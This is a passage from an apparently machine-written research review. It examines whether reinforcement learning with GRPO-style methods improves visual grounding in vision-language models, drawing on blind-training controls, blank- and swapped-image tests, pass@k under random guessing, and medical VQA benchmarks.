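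Medical SFT improved the probe on eleven of the twelve tasks and tied on the twelfth, with an average gain of 3.8 points. QoQ-Med's average difference from the base model was 1.2 points, with losses on three tasks, and QoQ-Med's answers were less accurate than the base model's on seven tasks. When Jeddi and colleagues drew up to 16 samples per question, OctoMed had higher pass@k than the base model, while QoQ-Med often had lower pass@k. Because different teams built these models with different data, the contrast can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

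Jeddi and colleagues ran their own training on one task per modality (OrganA, colon tissue and OCT scans). They used a variant of GRPO that accounts for consistency, starting once from the base model and once from OctoMed. Accuracy on the training task rose from both starting points, and the size of the gain depended on pass@16 before training.

In transfer tests, models trained on OrganA often improved in accuracy on OrganC and OrganS, which show the same organs from other angles. These gains more often came with lower pass@16 in models that had started from the unadapted base. Transfer from OrganA to pneumonia in chest X-rays brought smaller gains and more drops in pass@16. Between modalities (OCT to colon tissue, OrganA to colon tissue, and OrganA to OCT), accuracy hardly changed and pass@16 sometimes fell, especially without medical SFT.

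Based on these results, they recommend first measuring pass@k on a small validation set. If it is below a chosen threshold, they suggest using SFT on closely related data to raise it. If it is above, they suggest using reinforcement learning to make occasional successes reliable, while continuing to check pass@k for a collapse.

To try this out, they trained OctoMed with GRPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from PMC-VQA, a set built from figures in medical papers, and tested it on six medical benchmarks:

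| Benchmark | OctoMed | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 55.50% | 59.00% |
| MMMU (medical) | 56.47% | 62.94% |
| MedXpertQA (multimodal) | 35.00% | 34.50% |
| PathVQA | 63.00% | 65.50% |
| SLAKE | 84.00% | 88.00% |
| VQA-RAD | 79.00% | 79.00% |

The mean rises from 62.16% to 64.82%, though Jeddi and colleagues report the second figure as 64.91%. Most scores change in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. If so, the gain on PMC-VQA is seven questions and could be noise. The study also doesn't compare the recipe with SFT on the same 8,000 questions, or with the same GRPO training from the unadapted base model. The result is consistent with the recipe working, but it doesn't show that the order of the stages caused the gain.

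### How guessing inflates pass@k

The more serious problem is that random guessing can score high on pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of $1-0.75^{16}$, or 0.99. With nine options, as for colon tissue, it still reaches 0.85. Jeddi and colleagues interpret the gap between accuracy and pass@k as latent ability, but on multiple-choice questions, random guessing would produce much of that gap.

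A fall in pass@16 is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model can't interpret OCT scans and guesses at random on a balanced test of four-option questions, and training then leads it to answer "A" every time. Its accuracy stays at 25% while its pass@16 drops from 99% to 25%, even though it could never interpret the scans. Some of the losses that Jeddi and colleagues observed after GRPO could be of this kind. Their recipe has the same weakness, because a model that guesses at random on such questions would pass almost any threshold and be given reinforcement learning when it needed SFT.

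The problem also affects *All Roads Lead to Rome*, since four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. It affects the visual experiment of Yue and colleagues much less, because they kept only questions without options. For medical tasks, researchers could ask for free-text answers, or plot the curve for random guessing next to the model's own. They could also require more than one correct sample per question. Requiring at least eight of 16, for example, would lower a random guesser's score on four-option questions from 99% to about 3%. However, this stricter count would miss abilities that the model shows only rarely, which pass@k is meant to find.

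## Training with the images taken away

Pass@k counts a correct answer the same whether the model read it off the image or guessed it. To find out what the images contribute to training, researchers can train several copies of one model on the same questions with the same reward, changing only what accompanies each question: the real image, a caption, a uniform grey canvas or nothing. They then test every copy with the real images. If a copy that never saw a training image improves as much as one that did, the images added nothing to the gain.

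A model can need the image at test time even if its improvement didn't come from training with images. Suppose training without diagrams improves a model's algebra. To solve the triangle problem, it must still read the 40° off the diagram, so it fails if the diagram is missing.

### Half the gain without a picture

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran all four versions with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, rewarding only correct answers, and tested it on 601 others. They froze the vision encoder, so only the language model could change. A small VLM wrote the captions without seeing the questions. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds. Before training, the model scored 0.175 with the real images and 0.068 without any.

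| Training input | Gain with real images at test | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with no images at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | +0.238 | 1 | +0.036 |
| Caption | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.037 |
| No image | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.044 |
| Grey canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.032 |

At 7 billion parameters, training with grey canvases instead of real images produced a larger share of the gain. The untrained model solved 141 of the 601 problems, the model trained with real images solved 290, and the model trained with grey canvases solved 257. The gain with grey canvases was therefore 116 problems, compared with 149 with real images, a ratio of 0.78 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.92). The interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, because each 7B condition had a single run.

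The last column of the table shows that the gains nearly disappear when the test images are removed, even for models trained without images. These models therefore do use the diagrams at test time, and what they learned in training helps them do so.

*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found gains in physics and mathematics after replacing the training images with black ones. The study used GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. Its benchmark contains 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions that move the information step by step from the text into the picture. The researchers trained a 4B Qwen3-VL model on about 8,000 physics problems that another model had judged to need their images. On the text-only version, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.3% with real training images and to 20.9% with black ones. On the version with everything in the picture, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8%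 with real training images and to 13.0% with black ones.

The gap between the text-only and fully visual scores widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real images and to 7.9 after training with black ones. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that training did not improve visual grounding, but a gap in points tends to widen when both scores double. As a share of the text-only score, the fully visual score fell from 65% to 59% with real images and 62% with black ones. Real training images did not narrow the gap by either measure. However, on PhyX and OlympiadBench, two other physics benchmarks, the same model gained clearly more from training with real images.

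### Reading a value and finding a target

A geometry score combines several visual skills. Ye and colleagues tested three of them separately, using plots of labelled points. In cued readout, an arrow marks a point and the model reads its value. In find-and-bind, the question names the point, and the model must find it before reading its value. In discovery, the question gives only a relation, such as "the lowest point", so the model must also work out which point is meant.

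They scored the first two on pairs of images. The images in each pair come with the same question but differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer will give the same answer to both and score zero.

The 3B model started at 0.320 on cued readout, and Geometry3K training raised its score by 0.143 with real images and by 0.138 with grey canvases. On find-and-bind, where it started at 0.455, it gained 0.018 with real images and lost 0.028 with grey ones. The 0.018 gain falls within the margin that Ye and colleagues had set in advance as equivalent to zero. Training therefore made the model better at reading a marked value, whether or not it saw images during training, but hardly changed how well it found a named target. The model may have become better at turning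 information from the frozen encoder into a final answer, though the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

The 7B model did learn a little from the images. Its find-and-bind score rose by 0.035 after training with real images. With grey canvases it rose by 0.012, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Longer training made finding worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real images for 400 steps, in two separate runs:

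| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Find-and-bind, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Find-and-bind, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

The benchmark score peaked at step 200, but at step 400 it was still about two and a half times its starting value. By then, find-and-bind had fallen below the untrained model's level. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. The benchmark score also doesn't show how many individual results changed. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three. Besides being longer, these runs trained the vision encoder, kept problems that the shorter runs had filtered out, and used a different reward implementation, so it isn't clear that longer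 training caused the decline in find-and-bind.

The errors of the shorter, blind-trained runs may show where such losses come from. Each of the three grey-canvas runs lost between 45 and 51 find-and-bind pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three lost the same 39 pairs, where chance would predict one or two. There were 40 individual questions that all three runs got wrong, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. On 29 of those 39, at least one model trained on real images made the same mistake. Grey canvases can't have taught the models to misread particular plots, so the untrained model was probably already prone to these errors and training strengthened them, much as Yang's text models settled on one wrong answer after reinforcement learning.

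### Questions that cannot be answered without looking

Ye and colleagues explain the blind gains by what it takes to earn the reward. If a model can often earn it without the image, GRPO has no reason to favour looking. They propose that training questions should meet two conditions, which they measure on the untrained model by sampling 16 answers with the image and 16 without it. Let $b$ be the share of correct answers with the image and $q$ the share without. Visual necessity is the difference:

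$$\Delta q=b-q$$

Learnability requires $0<b<1$, so that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

Suppose the model answers the stomach question correctly in 12 of 16 attempts with the scan and in 8 of 16 without it. The question then has a visual necessity of 0.25 and is learnable. If the model got 12 right both ways, the question would still be learnable, but the scan would not improve the model's accuracy. If it got none right with the scan, GRPO would have no correct answer to reinforce.

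To meet both conditions, they generated plots in which they could control every fact. One plot has eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. The plot's twin is identical except that K8 is at (6, −1), so K8 is still the lowest point but the answer is 6. Since the question doesn't name K8, the model has to compare the heights of the points to find it, then read its x-coordinate.

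Other pairs prevent simpler strategies from working. In some, the change makes a different point the lowest. In others, the image changes but the answer doesn't, so a model can't succeed by treating every change as relevant. A second question asks only for the label of the point. Asking both questions about both twins of 720 scenes gave 2,880 training prompts. Without images, the untrained 7B model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%. For 92.9% of the prompts, the image raised the success rate and the model gave both right and wrong answers.

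Training used standard GRPO with five responses per prompt, a frozen vision encoder, and a reward split equally between correctness and format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy at discovery rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and to 0.875 after 100. A run with another seed reached 0.895. When grey canvases replaced the test images, accuracy fell to zero. The model also improved on the two easier tasks, which it had not been trained on. On the same plots, its accuracy rose by 0.280 to 0.890 at cued readout and by 0.330 to 0.950 at find-and-bind.

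Training on grey canvases produced almost none of this improvement. After 30 steps, models trained on real images scored 0.354 higher on average across four seeds than models trained on grey canvases, which scored slightly below the untrained model. Ye and colleagues ran the grey-canvas control for only 30 steps, so there is no control run to compare with the later rise to 0.875.

### Adding a shortcut to the same images

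The result of the grey-canvas control was nearly inevitable, because the model could learn the answer format but had almost no correct answers to learn from. At a success rate of 0.3%, only about 1.5% of groups of five contain both right and wrong answers. In the grey-canvas runs, 95% to 100% of groups were entirely wrong at the first step. The control confirms that the task needs images, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if it could get the same reward with or without using them.

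Ye and colleagues kept the images and added a text shortcut to the prompt: a caption for each training plot, written by a much larger VLM that had not seen the questions. The untrained 7B model, given only the caption, could answer 58% of the discovery questions about 8-point plots and about 45% of those about 12-point plots.

Models trained with captions earned almost the full reward by step 30, as did models trained on the images alone. But on 20-point plots without captions, the caption-trained models' accuracy rose by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for models trained on images alone. With captions at test, their accuracy reached at most 0.655, below every model trained on images alone. The images, questions and reward were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the captions. Models that could earn the reward by reading text learned much less about finding points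 in a plot.

These experiments support visual grounding, the second of the four claims that "reasoning" covers. They don't settle the first, whether the trained model can solve problems its base model could not. Questions selected for learnability are ones the base model sometimes gets right, so sharpening could account for much of the gain. The untrained model failed to name the right point for 35 of the 200 discovery questions on 20-point plots. It found the coordinate for 5 of those 35, and the trained model found it for 22 after 30 steps. But these are single attempts, and the untrained model might have named the right point if sampled repeatedly.

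In another variant, similar to the work by Abdulsalam and colleagues on combining skills, Ye and colleagues trained models to name the lowest point and, separately, to read the coordinate of a named point, but never to do both in one question. After 30 steps, the models had evidently combined the two skills. They scored between 0.695 and 0.720 on discovery, close to the 0.730 to 0.760 scored by models trained on discovery itself with the same seeds.

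Training only on plots lowered the 7B model's accuracy on MathVista from 0.682 to 0.532 after 30 steps. Training on a mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary visual questions avoided this loss, with a MathVista score of 0.696, and still raised discovery by 0.275 on a separate set of 20-point plots. On that set, training on plots alone raised discovery by 0.330, and training on ordinary questions alone barely changed it. A modest share of questions that require looking at the image may be enough, at least for coordinate plots. The equivalent for medicine would be two versions of one scan that differ only in whether the stomach is distended, which are much harder to make than a plot with one point moved.

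### Text-only training on medical questions

*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known medical study of this kind, trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on either text-only medical questions or questions with images. Text-only training gave the larger average gain.

The text-only set started with 23,493 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. The image set was PMC-VQA, with 176,948 questions that GPT-3.5 had written from the figures and captions of medical papers. Huang and colleagues had the 3B model answer every question 16 times and kept those it got right between one and six times. This left 16,512 text-only questions and 115,456 with images. They then tested the trained models on six medical image benchmarks:

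| Model and training | Average of six benchmarks | PathVQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 49.14% | 61.96% | 46.58% |
| 3B, text-only GRPO | 53.19% | 62.28% | 51.37% |
| 3B, image-text GRPO | 52.28% | 51.61% | 52.42% |
| 7B, untrained | 53.50% | 65.39% | 51.12% |
| 7B, text-only GRPO | 54.88% | 66.83% | 52.49% |
| 7B, image-text GRPO | 53.66% | 57.09% | 52.97% |

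The last column, calculated from the reported scores, shows that text-only training leads on average only because image-text training lowered accuracy on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, by 8 to 10 points. On the other five benchmarks together, image-text training is slightly more accurate at both model sizes. The most striking difference is on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, where the 3B model reached 75.56% with image-text training and 63.38% with text-only training.

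This comparison also differs from the blind controls in the geometry experiments, because the two sets contain different questions from different sources, and the model went through the text-only set five times and the image set once. Huang and colleagues suspect that the main problem is the quality of PMC-VQA, since GPT-3.5 may have written simplistic or faulty questions. A matched control would run the training twice on the PMC-VQA questions, once with their images and once with grey canvases. Without that control, the result is better evidence about these two datasets than about the value of medical images in training.

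Later tests of the released models don't reproduce the ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested the 7B models on 100 questions from each of four of the benchmarks, using the correct images as well as blank and swapped ones. With the correct images, the untrained model scored 56.5%, the text-only model 56.2% and the image-text model 58.8%. The largest difference is about ten questions out of 400, so the results are weak evidence that image-text training is better and don't support text-only training.

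Jeddi and colleagues tested a released 7B MedVLThinker model on all six benchmarks and measured an average of 53.60%, below the 56.47% of its base model. They don't specify which version they used, but its scores of 55.00% on PMC-VQA and 57.50% on PathVQA are close to those Huang and colleagues reported for image-text training, so it may not have been the text-only model. Their base model average is also about 3 points higher than the 53.50% in the original paper. Text-only training at 7B gained 1.38 points, less than half that difference, so the gain is too small to rely on when the choice of test questions and scoring can move the baseline this far.

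### Answer format, shortcuts or better reasoning

A model can gain from training without images in at least three ways. It may learn to format its answers so that the scoring program recognises them, to exploit patterns in the questions and answers, or to reason better from whatever information it has.

Learning the answer format is the easiest explanation to check. In the Geometry3K experiment, the scoring program could extract an answer from the untrained 3B model's response for 497 of the 601 problems. On those problems alone, Ye and colleagues found that training with a grey canvas still recovered 51% of the real-image gain, and training with no image recovered 54%. Xiang and colleagues measured the gains made after a model's format reward had passed 90%. On a school mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21.2 points with real training images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse,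 a benchmark of problems with diagrams, the gains were 9.6 and 3.9. Format therefore explains at most some of the improvement, and on MathVerse real images made a substantial difference once the model had learned the format.

Researchers can check for shortcuts in the question by removing the image during testing as well as training. A model that has learned to answer from the wording alone should keep its gain. On Geometry3K, most of the gain disappeared. The 7B model trained on grey canvases solved 116 more problems than the untrained one with real test images, but only 31 more with grey canvases. On ViRL39K, a broader collection of visual questions, most of the improvement was, by contrast, possible from text alone. A 3B model trained and tested on grey canvases gained 0.149, compared with 0.204 for one trained and tested on real images.

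Text that suffices for an answer doesn't prove a shortcut, however, since a model can also reason from what the text states. Multiple-choice questions add a further complication, because guessing makes a model look less dependent on images than it is. Ye and colleagues correct for this with

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scores 0.409 without images and 0.493 with them, so it seems to keep 83% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would score 0.377, and after the correction it keeps 27%. For the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the figure drops only from 85% to 66%, so the text there really does give away much of the answer.

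Xiang and colleagues deleted parts of the training text instead. In mathematics, removing the answer options reduced the gains from blind training, which suggests that the model had partly learned to choose among options without solving the problem. In physics, no single deletion accounted for the gains. Blind training still raised the 4B model's MathVerse score by as much as 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was removed, but by almost nothing when all of it was removed. The last result is consistent with the model learning either shortcuts or reasoning, since both require text or an image. It is evidence against the gains coming from learning the answer format, which the model could presumably still have practised without either.

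The case that GRPO improves reasoning rests on training a model in one subject and testing it in another. *X-Reasoner* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on mathematics questions without images, and gave no reward for format because the model already followed it well. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 40.6% on MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about images, and from 41.8% to 44.4% on the NEJM Image Challenge, a set of diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal. The average response grew from 122 to 232 words. Mathematics questions can't teach a model which diagnoses tend to be correct in a medical journal, so shortcuts specific to the test are unlikely to explain the gains in accuracy.

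These gains of two or three points are much smaller than the blind gains on Geometry3K, where training and test problems come from the same collection. Better reasoning may account for part of those larger gains, and familiarity with the problem type for the rest. The subject of the training text also mattered on OmniMedVQA, a broad set of medical image questions. Liu and colleagues measured a rise from 57.4% to 58.4% after training on mathematics and to 59.2% after training on text-only medical questions. The medical questions may have helped the model recall medical knowledge as well as reason with it.

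## Testing with blank or swapped images

Researchers can also make these substitutions on a trained model. They ask it each question with the right image and again with a blank or wrong one, then compare the answers. This requires no new training, so it works on any released model. If the answers depend on the images, some should change. It is harder to say how many, and much of the disagreement about GRPO's effect on visual grounding is about that number.

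### Four measures of image dependence

For their tests of medical models, Zafar and colleagues kept each question and its stored answer fixed and changed only the image. Let $A_{\text{real}}$, $A_{\text{blank}}$ and $A_{\text{swap}}$ be a model's accuracy with the correct image, with a uniform grey one, and with an image from another question in the same benchmark. Let $a_{\text{real}}$ and $a_{\text{swap}}$ be its answers to one question with the correct and the swapped image. The measures are:

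$$\text{blank drop}=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{blank}},\qquad \text{swap drop}=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{swap}}$$

$$\text{change rate}=P(a_{\text{real}}\neq a_{\text{swap}})$$

$$\text{claims without change}=P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{real}}=a_{\text{swap}})$$

A visual claim is a statement in the chain of thought that describes the image and adds information that the question doesn't give, such as "the stomach is distended". Zafar and colleagues call the drop from swapping images the Visual Reliance Score, the change rate Image Sensitivity, and the last measure the Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate.

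The swap drop is the share of questions answered right with the correct image and wrong with the swapped one (helpful changes), minus the share answered wrong with the correct image and right with the swapped one (harmful changes). In 100 questions, a model with 30 helpful and 20 harmful changes has the same swap drop, 0.10, as a model with 10 helpful changes and no harmful ones, but its answers switch between right and wrong five times as often.

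### What an unchanged answer can mean

Even a model that reads every image correctly would often give the same answer after a swap, so a low change rate does not by itself show that a model ignores its images. Suppose a model is always right about whether a CT scan shows a distended stomach, and half of the scans do. If the researchers replace each scan with another patient's at random, the correct answer will change only 50% of the time, and so will the model's. If 80% of the scans show a distended stomach, the model's answer will change only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time.

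A model that flips a coin for every answer also has a change rate of 50% on yes/no questions. The swap drop distinguishes the two models because, on the balanced set, it is 0.50 for the perfect reader and zero for the coin-flipping model.

Some models also change their answers when the image stays the same. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports that, on driving scenes, Kimi K3 changed its answer on 79% of identical images, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on 2%. Researchers need to subtract this noise before they can interpret how often answers change when the image is blanked or swapped. In the same study, SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action 90% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but only 10% of the time when the input contained no image. Results from tests with a blank image therefore don't carry over to tests with no image.

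Guessing also distorts the blank-image test, so Ye and colleagues correct for it. On MMVP, a benchmark of two-option questions, their untrained 3B model scored 66% with images and 50% without. The share of accuracy it kept without images is 76% before the correction and zero after it, because guessing alone would score 50%. However, the correction makes the estimates less precise. On BLINK, the corrected figure is 27%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 45% despite the benchmark's 1,901 questions.

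*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept more than half of their accuracy without images on every benchmark tested. That comparison uses raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scored 49% with images and guessed at random without them would also keep more than half of its accuracy, because random guessing scores about 25%.

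### Mathematics problems without their diagrams

The most striking blind result for a reinforcement-learned VLM comes from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K in two ways, with GRPO and with a variant of it called DAPO, as baselines for a training method of their own. They then tested both models on six benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics, with the correct images, with plain black or white ones, and with text only:

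| Training and benchmark | Correct images | Black or white images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, average of six | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| DAPO, MathVista | 61.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| DAPO, Geometry3K | 35.9% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| GRPO, average of six | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| GRPO, Geometry3K | 40.2% | 37.8% | 34.1% |

The model trained with DAPO did better without images. The GRPO model was more accurate overall and lost 3.7 points without images. Gao and colleagues call both models "blind reasoners" and blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. But they didn't test the untrained model without images on these benchmarks, so we can't tell from the table whether training made the models less dependent on images or the benchmarks never required them.

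Some questions clearly don't require their images. One asks which statement about making ammonia is incorrect, and basic chemistry is enough to answer it. On another question, the DAPO model calculated an angle of 75° without the diagram, then chose the option for 105°, which happened to be correct.

On a bar-chart question from MathVista, the model listed the same eight bar heights with a blank frame as it did with the chart. It could hardly have guessed all eight, so it may have memorised the chart. The match could also have come from editing, because Gao and colleagues used another AI model to shorten the responses they published.

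The Geometry3K scores conflict with those of Ye and colleagues. Without diagrams, their 3B model kept 39% of its accuracy before training and 25% after GRPO, so by this measure GRPO made it more dependent on diagrams. The 7B model that Gao and colleagues trained with GRPO kept 85%. Its accuracy without diagrams was slightly higher than the untrained 7B model's accuracy with them (33.8%).

The two models differ in size and training data, and the data may matter more. Ye and colleagues trained on Geometry3K's training problems. Before their separate runs on ViRL39K, they removed questions that overlapped with their tests. If Gao and colleagues left such questions in, their models could have learned some of the answers during training. A blind test of the untrained 7B model and a check for overlapping questions would help settle this.

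### Three versions of a medical model

Zafar and colleagues applied their measures to the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to the text-only and image-text GRPO versions of it from Huang and colleagues. These are the figures for all 400 questions and for two of the four benchmarks, with 100 questions each:

| Questions and model | Correct image | Blank | Swapped | Swap drop | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
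| All 400, untrained | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 0.127 | 48.2% |
| All 400, text-only GRPO | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 0.105 | 50.0% |
| All 400, image-text GRPO | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 0.100 | 39.8% |
| PMC-VQA, untrained | 50% | 29% | 25% | 0.25 | 63% |
| PMC-VQA, text-only GRPO | 44% | 30% | 25% | 0.19 | 65% |
| PMC-VQA, image-text GRPO | 57% | 48% | 44% | 0.13 | 55% |
| VQA-RAD, untrained | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.09 | 43% |
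| VQA-RAD, text-only GRPO | 63% | 51% | 49% | 0.14 | 42% |
| VQA-RAD, image-text GRPO | 63% | 44% | 46% | 0.17 | 29% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning raised accuracy but weakened visual grounding. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary for general readers, reports the same finding.

The evidence for either half is weak. The accuracies differ by only a few questions, and the overall swap drop fell by less than three points. The change rate fell more, from about 193 questions to 159. If the two sets of answers were independent, that would be about 2.4 standard errors, so the fall is probably not due to chance. But it happened only with image-text training, and a model that reads images perfectly can have the same change rate as one that guesses at random.

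The breakdown suggests that the fall was partly an improvement. For the untrained model, 26.8% of all questions had a helpful change and 14.0% a harmful one. A further 7.4% must have switched from one wrong answer to another. For the image-text model, 23.2% had a helpful change, 13.3% a harmful one, and 3.3% a switch between wrong answers. About half of the 8.4-point fall therefore comes from fewer switches between wrong answers, which does not lower accuracy. The 3.6-point drop in helpful changes is the part that could mean weaker grounding.

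On VQA-RAD, the image-text model's swap drop and blank drop were both almost twice those of the untrained model, although Zafar and colleagues describe its 29% change rate as a collapse in image sensitivity. They suggest that better text shortcuts could raise the swap drop, but a shortcut that uses only the text would work equally well with the wrong image.

A simpler explanation is that the model's answers became less erratic. If all 100 questions have two possible answers, every change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The table then implies 26 helpful and 17 harmful changes for the untrained model, and 23 helpful and 6 harmful for the image-text model. Harmful changes, where the wrong image had given the right answer, would account for 11 of the 14 fewer changes.

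The paper also emphasises that the text-only model kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy with blank images, getting 51 questions right compared with 63 with the real images. The untrained model kept about the same share (44 compared with 54), so training didn't cause this. The image-text model kept only 70%. If these are yes/no questions, random guessing would get about 50 right, so neither 51 nor 44 is evidence of a text shortcut.

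The wording of VQA-RAD and SLAKE questions still contains patterns that a model could learn if it trained on them. *MedProb* (2026) describes a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with a black image in place of every scan. The classifier answered 68.4% of VQA-RAD questions and 67.2% of SLAKE questions correctly.

On PathVQA, the text-only model scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the correct ones. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correct image distracts the model. But the 95% interval for the model's drop in accuracy after swapping runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which includes zero, as do the intervals for the other two models. With 100 questions, the result could easily be noise.

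PMC-VQA provides better evidence of a learned shortcut. Image-text training raised accuracy by 7 points with the correct images, but by 19 points with blank images and 19 with swapped ones. After correction for guessing among four options, the untrained model keeps 16% of its accuracy with blank images, while the image-text model keeps 72%. PMC-VQA is also the benchmark whose training questions were used to train the image-text model. That model's accuracy with blank images didn't rise on any of the other three benchmarks, so it seems to have learned patterns specific to PMC-VQA rather than a general tendency to ignore scans.

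### Visual claims alongside unchanged answers

The untrained model made a visual claim in 68% of its responses, the text-only model in 74% and the image-text model in 70%. Zafar and colleagues count a response as hallucinated visual reasoning if the model made a visual claim and kept its answer after the swap. This happened in 38% of responses for the untrained model, 40% for the text-only model and 43% for the image-text model.

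Unchanged answers would suggest that the model's visual claims are detached from its answers only if they were more common when it made a claim than when it didn't, and they hardly are. The image-text model's answer stayed the same in 60.9% of responses with a visual claim and 60.2% of all responses. For the untrained model, the figures are 54.5% and 51.8%. This measure therefore adds little to the change rate and has the same weakness. A model that read and described every scan accurately would still count as hallucinating on half of a balanced yes/no set.

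In one example, both GRPO models were given an abdominal CT scan, asked whether the liver was normal, and said yes. When a chest X-ray replaced the scan, both noted that it was the wrong kind of image. The image-text model then declined to give a definite answer, while the text-only model called the liver normal and described its size and shape, details that plainly did not come from the X-ray.

### A larger test on PMC-VQA

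Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, used the same measures on 2,000 PMC-VQA questions, 20 times as many, with the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL. Wang first trained the model with SFT on 10,000 other questions from the set, then continued with GRPO:

| Model | Correct image | No image | Swapped image | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.70% | 36.45% | 31.25% | 29.05% |
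| After SFT | 52.80% | 36.20% | 34.55% | 26.65% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 52.60% | 36.70% | 34.50% | 26.60% |

SFT lowered the change rate by 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.0), so a drop in that rate is not unique to reinforcement learning. GRPO had almost no effect on accuracy or helpful changes. However, the GRPO model in the table had trained on only 500 questions and answered without a chain of thought, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs that reward answers after written reasoning.

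Wang also followed individual questions. SFT removed 203 helpful changes and created 155 new ones, a net loss of 48. In one question about what a panel shows, the stored answer is hydrocephalus. The untrained model chose this answer only with the correct image. After SFT, the model also chose it with no image and with a swapped one. The question therefore no longer counted as a helpful change, even though the model still answered it correctly with the correct image. The model may still have used the image when it had one, since being able to answer without it doesn't rule that out. Across the set, the share of questions the model got right in all three conditions rose from 16.95% to 20.15% after SFT.

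### Rewarding a changed answer

If accuracy rewards allow a model to ignore the image, one remedy is to pay it for changing its answer when the image changes. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a model called CORAL this way, starting from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training image $x$, they found a very similar image $x^-$ and used the reward

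$$r=\mathbf{1}[a(x)=a^*]+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[a(x)\neq a(x^-)]$$

where $a^*$ is the stored answer and each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that changes with the image earns 1.5, and a wrong answer that changes earns 0.5.

They required $x^-$ to have a different stored answer, but that answer belongs to the question originally paired with $x^-$. For example, one CT scan might be stored with the question "Is there gastric fullness?" and the answer "Yes", and a nearly identical scan with the question "Is there a fracture?" and the answer "No". Training would then reward the model for changing its answer about the stomach, even though the stomach is distended in both scans. Such cases may not be rare, because similarity between the paired images averaged 0.967 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and some pairs reached 1.00.

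On the same 400-question design as the earlier study, CORAL scored 63.3% and the untrained model scored 56.5% (95% interval for the gain, 0.75 to 12.5 points). Harmful changes fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. The swap drop rose from 0.128 to 0.165, an increase that could be due to chance.

The two studies define image sensitivity in opposite ways. The earlier one measures the share of answers that change, so a higher score means more sensitivity, while the later one measures the share that stay the same, so a lower score is better. CORAL's score of 0.698 in the later study is the worst of the four models and means that it changed only 30.2% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the untrained model.

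Training that rewarded changed answers therefore produced a model that changed its answers less often. Fewer harmful changes accounted for 8.0 points of the 18-point fall, and fewer switches between wrong answers accounted for 5.7, which again suggests that a change rate can fall because a model has become steadier. But the experiment can't show that the extra reward caused any of the improvement, because CORAL trained on material from three of the four benchmarks and was not compared with a model trained on the same data with only the accuracy reward.

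The later study also reports accuracy with no image in the input:

| Model | Correct image | Blank image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Text-only GRPO | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| Image-text GRPO | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |
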